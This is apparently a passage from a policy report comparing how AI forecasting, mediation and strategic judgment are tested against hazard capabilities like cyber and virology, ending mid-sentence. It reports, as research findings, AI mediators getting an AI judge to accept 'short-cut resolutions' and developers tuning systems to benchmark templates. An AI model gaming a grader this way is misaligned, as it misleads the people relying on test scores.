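FutureEval provides the better evidence that tests drive effort. Hobbyists competing for a share of $50,000 built seven of its ten best bots in spring 2026. Many of them probably would not have built a forecasting bot without a tournament to enter. Cassi also kept refining its system while it was on the ForecastBench leaderboard, though perhaps mainly for its customers.

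Competition can also misdirect effort. Good Judgment notes that developers now know the templates and data sources behind the dataset questions, which were new to the superforecasters in 2024. A developer could raise its score by tuning a system to those data series without making it any more useful to a ministry worried about a coup.

### What an official tester could add

Private testers have measured AI's accuracy on public questions with short deadlines well enough to show rapid progress. An official tester that repeated their work would add little. It could do more by funding work they have been unable to do regularly and by testing AI on the questions governments face.

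Fresh human baselines are the clearest example. ForecastBench has gone more than two years without publishing a new human baseline, and the FutureEval series has no comparison with Pros for the second half of 2025. When the comparisons resumed, the Pros' lead over the bots had shrunk from 20 points to about one, so nobody can say exactly when the bots caught up. An official tester could pay a team of strong forecasters every season and let them discuss and update their predictions. Good Judgment has called for a similar contest, with questions from public and private decision makers, though it may well have an interest in supplying the forecasters.

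Governments also have forecasting questions they cannot publish. Publicly asking whether a particular general will defect, for example, could reveal that somebody is watching him. No public prediction market would exist for such a question, so an AI system could not rely on the market price for its forecast. A tester inside government could give these questions to AI systems and analysts under the same conditions and compare their forecasts with what happened.

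Many of the questions would be conditional, such as whether a ceasefire will hold if a neighbouring country withdraws its troops. FRI found about a year ago that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to Alexander, and it is working on a new test. It is also using Freeciv, an open-source strategy game, to study whether AI can predict the effect of a decision. Researchers can reload the same position, change one thing and see how the outcome differs, which they cannot do with a real war. FRI can develop these methods without a government, but it cannot easily get the classified questions to try them on.

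Governments also need better forecasts of AI progress. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics that year, and it did. One surprise is weak evidence, but Alexander says that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. A system that matches superforecasters on elections and share prices may therefore underestimate AI progress as they do.

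Stable funding would help keep results comparable. ForecastBench began with a three-year grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, which has since ended its forecasting fund. An official tester could commit to keeping the same questions, human standard and scoring scale for longer. On ForecastBench's scale, the superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts, because FRI's formula depends on the difficulty of all the questions in the pool. This doesn't affect rankings on a given day, but someone comparing the two dates could easily conclude that human forecasters had got worse.

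If AISI or CAISI received a model two months before its release, it could start the forecasts then and have a reliable score by launch day, despite the 50-day wait. Access to unreleased models would also let the institutes learn about strong forecasting systems that a developer kept for its own use, which would not appear on a public leaderboard. Neither institute would need to design a new benchmark, because it could give the model the ForecastBench questions and score the answers as FRI does.

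## How mediation and strategic judgment are measured

Tests of mediation and strategic judgment are fewer and more scattered than tests of forecasting. University researchers run most of them, usually only once. An AI developer, a think tank and a company that builds AI research tools run the others. None of these tests regularly compares the leading models with professional mediators or diplomats, so a government that wanted to use AI for mediation or strategic judgment would have to rely on partial evidence.

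### Mediation between simulated parties

In *SoCRATES*, Yun, Park and colleagues (2026) at South Korea's KAIST and Chungnam National University tested eight language models as mediators in eight kinds of dispute, including commercial, medical, legal and international ones. An AI agent searched the web for real conflicts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 turned each one into a scenario with a fixed list of contested topics. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then played all the parties. The researchers kept only the disputes that ended in deadlock all three times they were run without a mediator, which left 40.

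The mediator sees the background and the conversation but not the parties' private aims, and it can speak after any turn. When the talks end, DeepSeek rates the parties' agreement on each topic from 1 to 5, and the average becomes a score between 0 and 1. If *S*₀ is the score without a mediator and *S*₁ is the score with one, then

consensus gain = 100 × (*S*₁ − *S*₀) / (1 − *S*₀).

Suppose the parties reach an average rating of 2.6 on their own (a score of 0.4) and 3.4 with a mediator (a score of 0.6). The gain is 100 × 0.2/0.6, or about 33, which means the mediator closed a third of the gap between their unmediated score and full agreement. The best of the eight models, GPT-5.4-mini, averaged 34.4.

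The average gain across all eight models was 41.3 in transactional disputes, such as those between buyers and sellers, but 22.2 in international disputes and 16.6 in disputes inside organisations. One small model, Qwen3-30B, scored −7.9 in transactional disputes, which means the parties finished further apart than they would have without it.

Yun and colleagues warn that testing only transactional disputes, as earlier researchers mostly did, overstates how well AI mediates. They contrast their results with resolution rates of 80 to 90% in earlier single-domain studies. That contrast is partly misleading because a resolution rate counts settlements, while the consensus gain used in SoCRATES measures partial movement. SoCRATES also leaves out disputes that the parties could settle alone. Comparisons among its eight domains are sounder because the disputes in all of them were filtered the same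 way.

The models' gains also fell by between 18.9 and 64.1 points when the parties were competitive and put their own interests first. The two models that intervened fastest when agreement slipped had the two lowest average gains, so speed was not enough to help.

The automatic scoring seems reliable for what it measures. On 1,844 short exchanges, its ratings correlated at 0.82 with those of two experts, while a non-expert's ratings correlated at 0.33. But it measures only agreement between the parties, not their satisfaction, the fairness of the process or any repair of trust. SoCRATES also has no human baseline. Because the researchers tested only small versions of OpenAI's and Google's models, 34.4 is a poor guide to what the strongest models of December 2026 could do.

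*ProMediConv*, by Wei and colleagues, covers a narrower field. Its cases are all Chinese, come from 15 published books on mediation, and mostly concern neighbours, work, family and land. A language model rebuilt each case as a dialogue, keeping to the recorded facts and the relevant law. In the tests, AI plays the parties and also judges whether they have settled.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that was already years old, settled 85% of the test disputes. A small model that the researchers trained on the cases settled 91%, and it still settled 68% when they made it choose its tactics at random. The simulated parties seem to give in rather easily, so skill accounts for only part of the 91%.

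Mediators also sometimes got the AI judge to accept an agreement before dealing with everyone's claims, which Wei and colleagues call a "short-cut resolution". To detect this, they place each party's attitude at one of four stages and measure the average movement during the talks. If one of two parties advances two stages and the other does not move, the case scores 1. These scores had a 0.74 correlation with the verdicts of eight experienced mediators on whether disputes had been resolved. The trained model settled the most disputes but moved the parties by 0.99 stages on average, while an untrained model with more elaborate prompts moved them by 1.09.

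Governments already fund some tests of AI mediation through research grants. Public bodies in China and Singapore, for example, helped pay for ProMediConv. Such grants usually cover a single study rather than years of repeated testing.

### What a simulated party cannot show

Researchers simulate disputes largely because real mediation is confidential. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 330 disputes from a database published by China's Supreme People's Court, which leaves out the mediation itself to protect privacy. Simulation also lets a tester replay the same dispute with a different mediator, whereas real disputants would remember the first attempt.

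But simulated parties may be too reasonable. Chen and colleagues asked legal experts to compare simulated mediations with human ones in 20 disputes. The experts thought the simulated parties communicated more effectively in ten disputes and the humans in one. For avoiding offensive remarks, they preferred the simulated parties in six disputes and the humans in one. A mediator that does well with such parties has not had to deal with people who ramble, insult the other side or refuse to answer.

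Testers can tell a model to behave badly, but it may not do so in the way a person would. In SoCRATES, people who compared two conversations picked out the one with the more hot-tempered party 87% of the time. This shows that DeepSeek follows the instruction to act angry, but not that a furious human tenant would calm down in response to the same words. The cultural differences in SoCRATES are even more artificial, because each party's culture is a short summary of national average scores and everyone speaks English.

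Using one model for every party creates another problem, since a mediator may do well only because its style suits that model, much as Tabacof and Joglekar's small seller did best against familiar buyers. In *From Moderation to Mediation*, Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) had models intervene in quarrels from Reddit. Their results with simulated users followed different trends from their main experiment, in which AI judges graded the interventions. They concluded that testers also need to measure the effects on real conversations.

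The most serious limitation is that a simulated party has nothing at stake once the conversation ends. It doesn't have to pay the settlement, defend it to angry union members or keep living next door to the other party. It can't realise a week later that the mediator misled it. A simulation of this kind therefore can't show whether an agreement would last, however well it imitates the talks.

A government could still use these tests to rule models out. If a model fails to bring polite simulated parties closer together, it is unlikely to do better with real ones. A good score would justify only a trial with people.

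### Mediation between real people

Google DeepMind ran the best-known experiment with real people. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it with 5,734 people in Britain. Members of small groups privately wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without speaking to each other directly. The system then tried to write a statement that the whole group would endorse.

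The system does this by simulating an election. One language model drafts many possible statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings to choose a winner. Members then criticise the winning statement in private, and the system uses their comments to write a new one.

For a human baseline, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to act as mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the AI's. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The AI wrote its statements in seconds, while the mediators took several minutes.

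The discussions also brought people's opinions closer together. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When people only read each other's opinions, without a mediator, their opinions did not move closer. However, an exploratory analysis found similar movement when the human mediator's statement beat the AI's. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a good joint statement, whether a person or an AI writes it.

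This is better evidence than a simulation can give, because real people changed their minds. But the participants were not in dispute with one another, owed each other no money, and did not have to carry out what the group agreed. The human mediators were members of the public with some training, so the result does not show that AI beats professional mediators.

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (September 2026) comes closer to an ordinary quarrel. Real people play a buyer and a seller who disagree over matters such as a bad review. The study compares AI mediators with human novices, so here too the baseline is not a professional mediator. Both kinds of mediator can see what each side cares about most, which SoCRATES hides and a working mediator usually has to find out.

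The Habermas Machine also shows how much elicitation can matter in mediation. It used a small model that was already dated in 2024, but the researchers had trained it on people's ratings of earlier statements. They found evidence that it did better than Google's much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which they had only prompted.

In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) discuss what the experiments left open. A system that seeks approval from thousands of people might write something bland that nobody objects to. For 1,000 people, they suggest having the system find common ground at 100 tables of ten, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups, so that people can check each step. They also don't know whether people who never meet will stick to what they have endorsed, which is much the same gap as in the simulated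 tests.

Others doubt that agreement is the right thing to score. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites a critic, Volpe, who argues that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. People can benefit from a discussion that makes their disagreement clearer, but a score based on endorsement does not measure that benefit.

Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a €1 million trial of AI-assisted public deliberation with two English councils. More than 1,200 residents of Camden, in London, took part in the first phase, which was about adult social care. A council can learn from such a trial whether the whole process works, but the trial does not compare models. The evidence for using AI to draft a joint statement after a public consultation is already good enough to justify such trials. It is much weaker for divorces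 or ceasefires, where the parties have to live with the terms.

### Judging leaders' incentives

One way to test part of strategic judgment is to ask an AI to predict what leaders and institutions will do, then examine the reasoning behind its wrong answers. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, using the benchmark Bench to the Future 2. They all work for FutureSearch, which builds AI research agents, and they declare no funding or competing interests.

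The benchmark has 1,417 questions from October 2025 whose answers were known by the end of that year. FutureSearch saved about 15 million web documents when it wrote the questions. An agent can search this fixed archive as if it were still October, so testers can rerun the same question many times without later news reaching the agent.

The benchmark has enough questions to detect a difference of 0.004 in Brier score, which is about the penalty for being six percentage points away from the true probability on every question. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was the most accurate of four leading models, with a score of 0.131, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 0.143.

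When Liptay and colleagues gave every model the same research summaries and no search tools, Gemini overtook Opus, scoring 0.141 to Opus's 0.153 (lower is better). Opus had apparently led because it was better at finding information, while Gemini made better use of the evidence it was given. A ministry whose analysts already collect the evidence might therefore prefer a different model from a ministry that wants AI to do the searching.

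Expert forecasters then reviewed 130 of Opus's weakest forecasts. Some had the worst scores, and others trailed furthest behind those of a stronger system that FutureSearch had built. The second group helped separate avoidable mistakes from bad luck, since another AI had done much better with information from the same period. The experts considered most of the forecasts good, but found serious strategic reasoning errors in 24. Opus often misjudged what political and business leaders wanted, or whether they would do what they said.

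One question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers would call a new strike of at least a week before the end of 2025. Opus put the chance at 72%, and the stronger system put it at 30%. Opus's forecast was based mainly on a statement by the union's president that the next stage would be total, with no going back. But he had said the union would meet again before deciding, and talks had made progress on five of its seven demands. Opus found both facts but gave them too little weight. The union did not call the strike, and it signed an agreement with the government in December.

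In another case, Opus gave a 30% chance that Brazil's lower house would pass a recycling and reuse bill by the end of the year. Its forecast relied on the bill's long history of delays and didn't account for why the government might want it passed soon. Brazil was about to host the COP30 climate summit, and the house approved the bill 12 days before the summit opened. The stronger system counted the summit as a reason to act and gave a 70% chance.

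These examples are more useful to a foreign ministry than an average score because they show which kinds of advice it should check most carefully. But the 24 errors come from a sample of one model's worst forecasts, so they don't show how often the model makes such errors overall. No human team forecast the same questions, so it's unclear whether experienced diplomats would also have believed the union's president.

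A good forecast is also only part of a strategic decision. A model could correctly estimate a 70% chance that a rival will withdraw its troops and still recommend a reckless response if the rival stays. Liptay and colleagues suggest adding conditional questions, which would come closer to testing strategic decisions.

The frozen archive makes the test easy to repeat on old models but not on new ones, which may know what happened after the questions were written. Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, appeared to know this. FutureSearch therefore has to produce new questions and a new archive as models advance, much as AISI has to build harder cyber ranges.

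### Scoring choices without right answers

The think tank CSIS and Scale AI, a company that supplies AI training data and evaluations, created the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2025), which has 400 multiple-choice scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a country has declared a border treaty void, and the model must advise it either to accept the border or to send troops into the disputed area.

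The benchmark has no right answers, so it scores how often a model recommends each kind of action. CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, a public dashboard of the results, shows that in scenarios with two options, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to use force about 17% of the time and a small Llama model from Meta about 45%.

These percentages measure how often a model recommends force, not how good its judgment is. A model that never recommended force would score 0%, but it would be a poor adviser to a country under attack. The choices are also more limited than real ones, since a diplomat in the border dispute would probably propose new talks before choosing either option.

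The benchmark is more informative about consistency. The testers swapped the countries in each of 400 scenarios to produce 66,473 questions. Models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain in the same situation. Some differences could be reasonable, because countries have different armies and allies. But an official who knew about the pattern could check whether a model's advice depended too much on a country's name. The large number of questions makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because each scenario appears about 166 times on average with different country names.

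CSIS has repeated parts of this work. It added a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in April 2025 and later ran a follow-up study of nuclear decisions with seven American and Chinese models. DeepSeek's model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 10% of the crisis scenarios, according to CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* (May 2026). The main benchmark still lags behind new models. Its conference version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (2026), covers eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024.

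A defence ministry could use such a test to check a model for alarming tendencies before using it in crisis planning, but the scores would not show which model gives the best advice.

### How the tests compare with cyber testing

| Skill | Tester | Repetition on new models | Human baseline | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | AISI, a government institute | Regular, with harder tasks as models improve | Experts' working times, some measured and some estimated | Real attack techniques on simulated networks |
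| Forecasting | A nonprofit and an online platform | Continuous on ForecastBench, in most seasons on FutureEval | Superforecasters from 2024 on ForecastBench, new professional forecasts on FutureEval | Real future events, mostly with short deadlines |
| Mediation | Universities and Google DeepMind | Mostly single studies | None in SoCRATES; trained members of the public for the Habermas Machine | Simulated disputes, or real people with little at stake |
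| Strategic judgment | FutureSearch; CSIS with Scale AI | New questions needed for FutureSearch's test; occasional additions by CSIS | None, though experts reviewed some forecasts | Real past events, or invented crises with two or three options |

AISI's cyber tests differ most from mediation tests in repetition and human baselines. Both kinds of test use simulations, but simulation reduces the value of a mediation test more. An attack that works on a program in a simulated network will usually work on the same program elsewhere, while a sentence that calms a simulated landlord may have no effect on a real one.

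### Neglect and difficulty

Some parts of mediation and strategic judgment lack tests because they are hard to measure, and others because nobody has paid for tests that are feasible.

Human baselines seem to be missing mostly because of neglect. SoCRATES runs its disputes in writing, so a professional mediator could take the AI's place. If three mediators each handled all 40 basic disputes and spent an hour on each, the work would take 120 hours, a small fraction of the time needed for new baselines on long software tasks. A diplomat who spent a minute on each of the 400 CSIS scenarios would finish in less than seven hours, and Jensen and colleagues suggest giving the scenarios to scholars and foreign-policy professionals. Their responses would show whether a model is more aggressive than the people it might advise, though not which answers are right.

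The shortage of results for the strongest models also seems to come from neglect, or at least from small budgets. SoCRATES used GPT-5.4 to write its scenarios but tested only the smaller version of that model as a mediator. Running Opus 4.6 on Bench to the Future 2 cost about $0.55 a question, or roughly $780 for the whole set. Writing the questions and saving the documents presumably cost far more, but a tester has to do that only once for each generation of models.

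Difficulty explains other gaps better. Researchers cannot access most real mediations because they are confidential, and more money alone would not persuade the parties to share their records. A court or ministry could ask for consent more easily than a university could, at least in its own mediation schemes. For small disputes, it could also follow the parties for a year or two to see whether they kept their agreements. Such follow-up cannot show whether strategic advice in a crisis was right.

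## Whether the imbalance misleads people about which capabilities lead

Because governments mostly test AI for hazards, people may think that AI is more advanced at dangerous skills than at useful ones. This worry combines three claims: hazard capabilities really are ahead of coordination skills, they look ahead because testers give them more attention, and decision-makers believe something false as a result. Any of these can be true without the others. For instance, hazard capabilities might be a year ahead but look two years ahead. Or the published record might be badly distorted, but ministers might never read it and instead base their views on their own use of chatbots.

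Virology and forecasting are the only hazardous and coordination skills that can be roughly compared, and the evidence suggests that AI really is further ahead in virology. Unequal testing could easily make hazardous capabilities appear to be ahead of mediation and strategic judgment even if they aren't. But surveys show that people both overestimate and underestimate AI, with no clear tilt towards overestimating hazards.

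### Why the published figures cannot be ranked

AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. Bastani and colleagues estimated that models' Brier scores on ForecastBench were improving by about 0.016 a year. These rates can't be compared, although the cyber figure sounds much faster. Task length has no upper limit, while a Brier score can't fall below zero and in practice can't get close to it, because some events are unpredictable.

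Suppose that a perfect user of all public information would score 0.07 on ForecastBench, where lower scores are better, and that the best model improves from 0.101 to 0.085 in a year. Its score falls by only 16%, but its avoidable error, the part above 0.07, falls by about half, from 0.031 to 0.015. If a perfect forecaster would instead score 0.03, the same improvement removes less than a quarter of the avoidable error. Because the true limit is unknown, nobody can tell whether an improvement of 0.016 a year is fast or slow.

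Forecasting scores may also level off for reasons unrelated to AI. Alexander discusses Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are sceptical of near-term superintelligence, think good human forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. If they are right, AI's forecasting scores will soon stop improving while its cyber scores continue to rise, and a careless reader could conclude that AI had stopped getting better at a useful skill while improving rapidly at a dangerous one.

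A fairer measure is the crossing date, the date on which a model first matched a stated group of people. It puts every skill on the same scale, in months, but it depends heavily on the group chosen. In October 2024 the public's median forecast ranked second on ForecastBench, ahead of every model, and a year later it ranked 22nd. Models therefore overtook the public at least nine months before they matched superforecasters in July 2026.

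### How unequal testing creates a false lead

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI passes human experts at two skills on the same day. Testers check one skill every month and elicit each model's best performance. They check the other once a year, with so little elicitation that models need another four months of progress to reach expert performance on the test.

Testers detect the crossing half a month late on average for the skill with monthly tests. For the skill with yearly tests, the model becomes able to pass the weak test four months late, and the next test comes six months after that on average, so testers detect the crossing ten months late. Someone who compared the two announcements would see a 9.5-month lead that didn't exist. Rare testing accounts for 5.5 months of that apparent lead, and weak elicitation accounts for the other four.

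Four months may be a small allowance for weak elicitation. In forecasting, Alexander reports a Metaculus estimate that good scaffolding, the software that guides a model through its research, is worth nine months of progress in the underlying models. Several people in the field told him this was too low. AISI's experiment with computing budgets suggests a similar figure for cyber tasks. A model with a large budget could handle tasks about six times as long as the same model with a small one. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, they take about a year to improve that much.

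Small research groups are therefore likely to be late in announcing that a model has crossed a threshold, whatever skill they study. Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), based on consultations with researchers and funders in ten countries, warns that independent testers with little computing power end up reporting the limits of their budgets as limits of the models. The warning concerns cyber research, which receives far more official attention than mediation.

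A hazard capability has already been detected late. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, built a test of 322 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. Virologists wrote the questions from their laboratory experience, other experts reviewed them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that virologists scored 22.1% on average, even on questions chosen to suit their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions chosen for them.

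SecureBio set out to learn whether models could match virologists and found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had already beaten the median virologist. The results came out in spring 2025, so this went unnoticed for more than a year. Frequent general biology tests had not revealed it because nobody had compared models with suitable experts on this particular skill.

In the same case, SecureBio removed part of the bias by running older models on its new test, which let it date the crossing from a model's release instead of from the day the test was ready. A university could do the same with a mediation test as long as developers still offered their older models. Dating crossings this way corrects for rare testing but not for weak elicitation, because an old model that failed only because it lacked good tools will fail again without them. As Barnett and Thiergart argue,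 tests give only a lower bound on ability, so the date of the first success is the latest possible crossing date.

The number of tests creates a separate bias, because people notice the first announcement that AI has beaten experts at something. Suppose AI is equally good at two broad skills, and the dates when it first beats experts on different tests of each skill follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of six months. If one skill has 20 tests, the earliest of these dates will fall, on average, about 11 months before the mean date. If the other has two tests, the earliest will fall only about three months before it. The skill with more tests will appear to lead by nearly eight months.

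This figure assumes that the tests are independent, but a better general model tends to improve results on all of them. If half of the variance in crossing dates came from causes that all tests of a skill share, the false lead would shrink to about five and a half months. Comparing the average or median crossing date for each skill would remove the bias, though with two tests the average would be very uncertain.

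Delay and the number of tests could together give hazardous capabilities a false lead of well over a year. A missing human baseline is worse, because testers can't report that a model outperforms professional mediators if no mediator has taken the test. The published results would look the same whether AI had already surpassed mediators or was years behind them.

### Biases in favour of coordination skills

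Other features of the tests make AI's coordination skills look better than they are. AI mediators can get inflated scores when the parties are simulated or when the tests cover only commercial disputes. If an AI settles 90% of the disputes in such a test, a newspaper could report that it has overtaken human mediators.

Forecasting has a similar problem. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters surveyed by FRI raised concerns about the age of the human score and the advantage that data-heavy questions give AI.

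One respondent added that if testers evaluate enough AI systems, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. Suppose that 20 systems are all slightly worse than the superforecasters, and that each has an independent 5% chance of beating them by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This is the earliest-of-many effect again, but here it favours a coordination skill, because ForecastBench has hundreds of entries.

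Secrecy also hides some progress in hazard capabilities. According to the Paris Peace Forum, a June 2026 US executive order created a classified process in which the National Security Agency tests the cyber skills of leading models and shares its findings only as appropriate. If the agency found that a model could break into a well-defended network, the public might not hear of it for months. Secrecy could therefore lead the public to underestimate how far hazard capabilities are ahead, while officials with access to the results would be better informed.

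These biases don't cancel neatly. Outsiders test AI forecasting every two weeks, and companies work hard on their entries, so delays in testing probably distort the results less than the age of the human baseline and the choice of questions. The public record may well make AI forecasting look slightly better than it is. Rare testing, weak elicitation and missing baselines make AI look worse at mediation and strategic judgment, but artificial tests make it look better. Nobody has measured any of these effects well enough to say which is larger.

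### A rough comparison of virology and forecasting

Going by published dates, AI passed the human benchmark in virology troubleshooting about 29 months before it matched the one in forecasting. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the median virologist in February 2024, and AI systems drew level with the superforecasters in July 2026.

But the virology baseline is a typical individual specialist, while the forecasting baseline is the combined judgment of an elite group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* allows a fairer comparison, because it reports results for five teams of virologists who also took SecureBio's test. By April 2025 o3 could match the best team. Measured against strong groups in both fields, virology's lead shrinks to about 15 months, though it could be longer, because an earlier model might also have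 matched the team.

FRI tests forecasting so often that slow detection can't explain most of those 15 months. Some biases make AI forecasters look better than they are, and correcting for them would make the lead longer. Chance is harder to rule out, because the comparison uses only one test of each skill. If crossing dates vary as widely as in the invented example, two equally advanced skills would show a gap of at least 15 months about 8% of the time.

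The lead also applies only to answering questions about virology. In the laboratory trial, access to AI did not significantly help novices. Someone who heard that AI had "passed experts in virology" in 2024 might reasonably imagine a much more dangerous ability than the one SecureBio measured.

### What experts and the public believe

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has repeatedly asked people to predict AI's abilities, and some of the outcomes are now known. Its largest such project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public (*Introducing LEAP*). FRI has run separate surveys on biological risk. The table compares four predictions with what happened.

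| Prediction | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| When AI would match the best of five teams of virologists | After 2030, according to most respondents | By April 2025 | Underestimated AI |
| Share of novices with AI who would complete three laboratory tasks | 27% | 5.2% | Overestimated AI |
| When AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench | Superforecasters 2028, experts 2030, public 2033 | Roughly level by July 2026 | Probably underestimated AI |
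| Longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 | Probably underestimated AI |

People underrated AI at both virology and forecasting. If the emphasis on hazard testing had given them an exaggerated view of hazards, they should have overrated AI at virology and underrated it only at forecasting. The error was larger for virology, where most of the 46 experts and 22 top forecasters gave dates at least five years too late. For forecasting, the median expert's date was about three and a half years too late, if matching human performance is good enough. The difference between the errors is only weak evidence against the claim that people exaggerate hazards, because the surveys had different respondents and took place at different times.

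The virology error fits the more general idea that people underrate skills nobody has measured. Respondents made their forecasts before they could see how models performed on SecureBio's test. Virologists themselves seem to have been unaware of how good the models were. When SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had taken part whether a model as good as they were would help their work, almost all expected large productivity gains. None of them was using language models in the laboratory, although models that good already existed.

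Publishing test results doesn't always correct people's expectations, as forecasting shows. Four months after Bastani and colleagues projected that AI would match the human score in November 2026, the median expert in LEAP still didn't expect AI to beat it until 2030. The results were public and free, but most experts either hadn't seen them or didn't believe the trend would continue. People could ignore the results of an official mediation test in the same way.

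People seem to underestimate AI in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy* covers 38 questions, resolved by mid-2025, from an earlier tournament on major risks to humanity. Superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall, and both groups underestimated AI progress. An official who underestimates every AI skill equally may misjudge when each will arrive but still rank them correctly.

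The one clear overestimate concerned the laboratory trial. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median virologist expected 40% of novices with AI to succeed, and the median superforecaster expected 16%. Hazard testing may have misled respondents if good scores on written tests led them to expect too much in the laboratory. But the virologists also predicted that 30% of novices without AI would succeed, and only 6.6% did, so much of their error came from underestimating how hard the work is for beginners.

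Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate for 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together. A realistic test can therefore correct an impression created by written tests, at least among people paid to read the results.

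Views of AI's harms and benefits give only indirect evidence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public only 35%. If publicity about hazard tests were making people too afraid of AI, we might expect the public to give a higher figure than the experts. The public may hear little about the tests, or may expect less of AI in general.

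The survey question closest to strategic judgment appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In spring 2026, FRI asked whether AI would make Americans better or worse at making difficult decisions over the next 20 years. Among experts, 58.3% expected an improvement, compared with 36.9% of the public, 39% of whom expected people to get worse. So experts, who presumably know most about hazard tests, are also more hopeful about AI as an aid to judgment. But the question is about AI's effect on people, and someone could believe both that AI gives excellent advice and that relying on it makes people worse at deciding.

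A later LEAP survey on the benefits of AI asked about health, longevity, wealth and happiness, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. These are sensible subjects for a survey of benefits, but the answers can't show whether people underrate AI's ability to help countries reach agreements.

### What policymakers read

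A minister is more likely to read a summary of the evidence than a benchmark. The best-known summary is the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 30 countries and international organisations help to guide it by nominating expert advisers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has about seven pages each on cyberattacks, on biological and chemical risks, and on influence and manipulation, and about eight on loss of control. It has no separate sections on forecasting, mediation or strategic judgment.

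The chapter on current capabilities is more relevant, since it is meant to describe what AI can do in general. Its summary table lists five things most experts agree AI can do, including holding fluent conversations in many languages and writing code for narrow tasks, and five it can't, such as carrying out projects lasting several days without help. None of the ten is a coordination skill. Elsewhere the chapter briefly mentions research on using AI conversations to find common ground in democratic debates. It also says models struggle with long-term planning, which is part of strategic judgment.

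The imbalance is deliberate. Governments asked for a report on AI safety, and the 2026 edition concentrates on new risks from the most advanced systems. Bengio and colleagues also state that AI can bring large benefits. A reader who knows this has no reason to treat seven pages on cyberattacks as a sign that AI is better at hacking than at mediation.

The graph of benchmark results in the same chapter covers programming, mathematics and science. A reader who relied on it would mostly learn that AI is good at technical subjects. Commercially useful skills may therefore draw as much attention away from coordination skills as hazards do, and running fewer hazard tests would not change that.

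Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that no single source brings together the evidence on AI's capabilities and keeps it up to date. Policymakers therefore have to piece it together from many benchmarks, and they will probably notice the skills with the most tests and the clearest summaries. This makes mistaken impressions about which capabilities lead more likely.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a companion document, has similar priorities. Casper and Mindermann were the lead writers for more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The policy summary begins with cyber misuse, followed by biological and chemical security, and calls for harder cyber tests and more uplift studies. If governments follow this advice, the difference in the number of tests will grow, and so will the bias from looking at the earliest crossing.

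### How to test the claim

None of the surveys described above asked officials whether AI is more advanced in hazard capabilities or coordination skills and then compared their answers with the results of equally good tests of both.

The first part would use pairs of tasks that are alike in format, length and realism. It could pair SecureBio's questions about failed experiments with questions about failed negotiations, which experienced mediators would write from their own cases and other mediators would review. It could also pair a step-by-step attack on a simulated network with a simulated dispute that takes a professional equally long to handle. AISI's persuasion experiments would pair well with mediation between real people who disagree, since both need human participants.

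Each pair would need equal conditions:

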